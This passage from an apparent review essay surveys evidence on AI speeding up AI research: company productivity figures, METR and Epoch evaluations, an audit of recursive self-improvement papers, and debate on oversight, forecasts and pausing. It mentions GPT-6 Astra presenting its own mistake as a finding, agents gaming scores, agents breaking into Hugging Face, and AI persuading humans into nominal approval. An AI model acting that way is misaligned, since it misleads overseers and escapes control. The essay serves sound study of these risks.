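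Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies similar reasoning to code output. If the half of the job that isn't coding were a strict bottleneck, output could at most double, however fast coding became. Output rose eightfold, so either the other work has sped up too or staff are producing code they would once have skipped. Anthropic reports some code of the second kind, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Such work is useful but may do little to bring the next model closer.

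In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

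The 76% success rate is the share of sessions in which another Claude model judged that Claude had clearly completed the task without needing corrections. Zhou's experiments showed that a model can readily accept wrong answers that look plausible. Staff also chose which tasks to give Claude, and the mix changed over time. A rise of 50 percentage points in six months is probably too large for these problems to explain entirely. Anthropic adds that staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, but this would also happen if they had stopped watching closely.

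### The 129 moments

The comparison of next steps comes closest to measuring judgement. Anthropic searched research sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

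The researcher was at a disadvantage because the judge knew the researcher's choice had led to a detour. Nobody tried the model's suggestion, so any problems with it were never discovered. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison and treats the researcher's choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models. With 129 moments, the 64% has a margin of error of about eight points either way from chance alone.

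Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the best model won 64% of the weak moments and 20% of the strong ones, more than two-thirds of all moments would have to be weak for it to beat the researcher more often than not. The trend from 51% to 64% is fair evidence that the models are getting better at suggesting next moves, but the test is not evidence that replacing the researcher would improve the research.

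People also still decide which problems to work on, as they did in Anthropic's April study, in which agents worked on an open safety problem. Anthropic says there are large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals.

### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

Later evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

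METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the ratio were 1.3 or 3.

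METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of this acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

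Small differences in estimates of how much AI speeds up research can matter. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold gives weak protection if the estimate is this uncertain and is made by the company that would have to act on it.

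The faster progress may instead be due to large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason before answering. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's scores showed a similar jump a year or so later, which may have come from the same kind of training. This explanation also fits the smaller figure for all developers combined. METR's staff saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, but they can't publish most of it, so readers have no good way to choose between the two explanations.

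### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity of 13 of the company's models before post-training, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity is the average log loss described earlier, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these results and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, or 7.1 times as fast.

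A loss curve can't show what caused an improvement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, which would make the loss fall suddenly even if AI had contributed nothing. The earlier data support part of this account. The measure hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

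The measure also leaves out post-training. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the sharp break in OpenAI's loss data doesn't appear in two capability indices. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. So a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss doesn't mean that AI development has become seven times as fast.

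### Tests on real research work

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a program can mark. The research group Epoch AI instead gives models work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marks the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average in October 2026. Every output would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it.

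In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Errors like this are especially harmful in unattended research, because the next experiment may build on the false finding.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer versions of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's capability index. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed relies on a similar index, so a rise in that index may not mean an equal rise in research ability.

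Epoch's test can also understate progress, because removing tasks once models master them keeps the average low. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The tasks also come from one small organisation, and making graphics for publication has little to do with training a model.

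METR's tests show a similar split. The length of task that leading models can complete, measured by how long it takes a person, has been doubling about every four months. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues present the underlying evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (2026) and warn that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

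These results are compatible with Anthropic's 76%. An engineer who asks Claude to find out why training jobs keep crashing can see whether the crashes stop, even if the search was open-ended. There is no similar signal to show whether a research plan is good. Much of AI development consists of problems like the crashing jobs, so AI could speed it up a great deal while remaining poor at planning research.

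### Whether studies measure recursion

A fixed method of improvement could produce both faster progress and better models, so neither shows that the method itself is improving. Showing that takes a different test, which few researchers run. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, collected papers up to 17 October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement. Of the 114 that ran and evaluated an improvement loop, 90 described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

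| What the study reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some test of the final system beyond the development tasks | 90% of 90 |
| A test on tasks that had played no part in choosing changes | 60% of 90 |
| At least two independently tested reruns of the whole loop | 22% of 90 |
| A comparison of earlier and later improvement procedures from the same start, with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claimed a better procedure |

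Testing on separate tasks matters because choosing the highest score favours lucky results. Suppose a system tries 99 changes that make no difference, and chance moves each test score by about two points (one standard deviation). If the system keeps a change whenever it beats the best score so far, it will accept about four changes on average and report a gain of about five points, even though the expected gain on new tasks is zero.

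The comparison in the last row is a swap test. Chen and colleagues explain the need for it with two versions of a system, A and B, that have the same score. Any procedure can improve A by 0.1 and B by 0.8, because B has more easily fixed faults. If the old procedure was applied to A and the new one to B, the new one looks eight times as good, though the two are equally good. Repeating the whole history won't reveal this if the old procedure is always applied to A and the new one to B, so researchers have to apply both procedures to the same version.

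An AI assistant did most of the coding for the audit, and it made mistakes. In a random sample of 30 studies that a person also coded, 81% of its entries matched the final agreed ones. The results were even less favourable in this human-checked sample, where 45% of the studies that called themselves recursive used separate tasks and 14% tested reruns. The audit covers only papers that use the phrase, most of them from 2026, but a comparison set of 20 well-known works showed the same pattern.

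The improvement procedures may still have improved, but the test that would show it is missing. The companies' figures lack this test too. Anthropic's exercise in speeding up training code comes closest to a swap test, because every Claude model starts from the same program. The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up is strong evidence of better optimisation, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. But Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training. A fuller test would give an old and a new Claude the same unfinished model and the same computing budget, then compare the models they produced.

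### Approval in name only

Companies can keep people in charge of every important step in developing AI and still lose control of the process in practice. Conitzer imagines an AI that does all the work of building its successor while people only supply hardware or approve its proposals. They may stop understanding what they approve and carry on because the AI argues that doing so is safe. Their oversight would then be nominal, because they could refuse a proposal but would have no real basis for deciding whether to.

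Conitzer compares this with a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to resist the arguments of an AI with far more knowledge than they have. More approval steps won't help with this, and may worsen the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

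Producing code faster can, by itself, reduce human oversight to a formality. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing 200 lines of code, each line got 18 seconds. With eight times as much code and the same hour, each line gets just over two seconds. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck, which is partly reassuring because it suggests that people still hold work back until they have checked it. But a bottleneck also gives a company under competitive pressure a reason to check less.

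Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they join the codebase. This is a useful extra check, but when the company tested it on old changes, it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. Anthropic's human engineers had written that faulty code, and Claude may be worse at spotting faults in code that another Claude wrote, since both may share the same blind spots. A company could measure how well its people and programs review code by planting known faults in some changes and counting how many they catch.

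### How fast it could go

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

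These forecasts are not independent. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, and Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. If Anthropic's recent gains came largely from a one-time change in training, as nostalgebraist suggests, both forecasts would lose much of their support.

The forecasts also depend on whether AI can take over all of the work. If AI did 90% of it instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to ten times. If AI did everything, that limit would disappear, and the pace would depend on computing power and how efficiently the AI used it. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. It also suggests that "research taste" may be another ability that models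 lack for a while and then acquire. The Epoch and METR results show that models still lacked much of it in late 2026, but they don't show how long this will last.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will end in superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology's capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a machine can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

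This is partly a disagreement about what to forecast. An AI might surpass every human researcher in 2027 while hospitals and courts take decades to adapt. Anthropic similarly notes that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen early. But the slowness of institutions is less reassuring when an AI acts without their permission, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

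### Conitzer's missing framework

Conitzer doubts that anyone has a sound basis for predicting the outcome of recursive self-improvement. At an event run by the safety organisation FAR.AI in October 2026, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The proposals ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure that an AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that members had imagined very different results.

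He sees three possibilities if the process doesn't fizzle out. AI might become a much stronger version of today's systems and remain mostly in the digital world. It might act directly in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, while still reasoning in ways people can follow. Or it might think in terms that people can't grasp, in which case they couldn't give it useful feedback. Better cybersecurity would help most in the first case and might be irrelevant in the third. Existing theorems don't show which to expect, since even the capacity theorem only gives the conditions under which a self-modifying system can learn reliably.

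He argues persuasively that people know very little, but precautions may not need to wait for a complete theory. Some precautions, such as being able to halt a training run, would be useful in at least the first two cases.

### Using AI for alignment research

Many people who work on safety at AI companies hope to automate alignment research, so that AI works out how to keep its successors in line with what people want. People may be too slow to do this themselves if capabilities advance quickly. Anthropic's April study showed that AI agents can do some of this research cheaply when their results can be scored reliably.

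Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that automating alignment is harder than it looks. Conitzer goes further and calls full automation a contradiction in terms. He argues that the AI that takes over the research is the last system that people align. If they misalign it, they can't trust its later findings to correct the mistake, and they are unlikely to align it correctly without a clear idea of the dangers. He thinks an automated process is better than none if self-improvement goes ahead anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

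His objection applies most strongly to handing over everything at once. AI can propose experiments and search for flaws while people keep control of the goals and test the results, and Conitzer supports some help of this kind. But alignment has few checkers as reliable as Lean. An AI that gamed its score in research on its successor, as agents did in the April study, could produce a convincing but wrong safety result.

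### Slowing down

Anthropic says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It expects it would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would mostly change which company is ahead. For a joint pause, several companies in different countries would need to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. They would also need to detect cheating, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

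At the FAR.AI event, some people compared the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started self-improvement, but each party gains by starting it. Others rejected the comparison. It fails, for example, if a developer expects self-improvement to be disastrous for the developer as well as for others, because it then has no reason to start, even if a rival might.

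Pachocki has proposed a more gradual approach based on pretraining loss. Companies would agree on limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing its own loss curve and writing that companies "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But he also sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, despite the risk of reward hacking. They could also find better training methods while waiting, then advance quickly once the limit rose.
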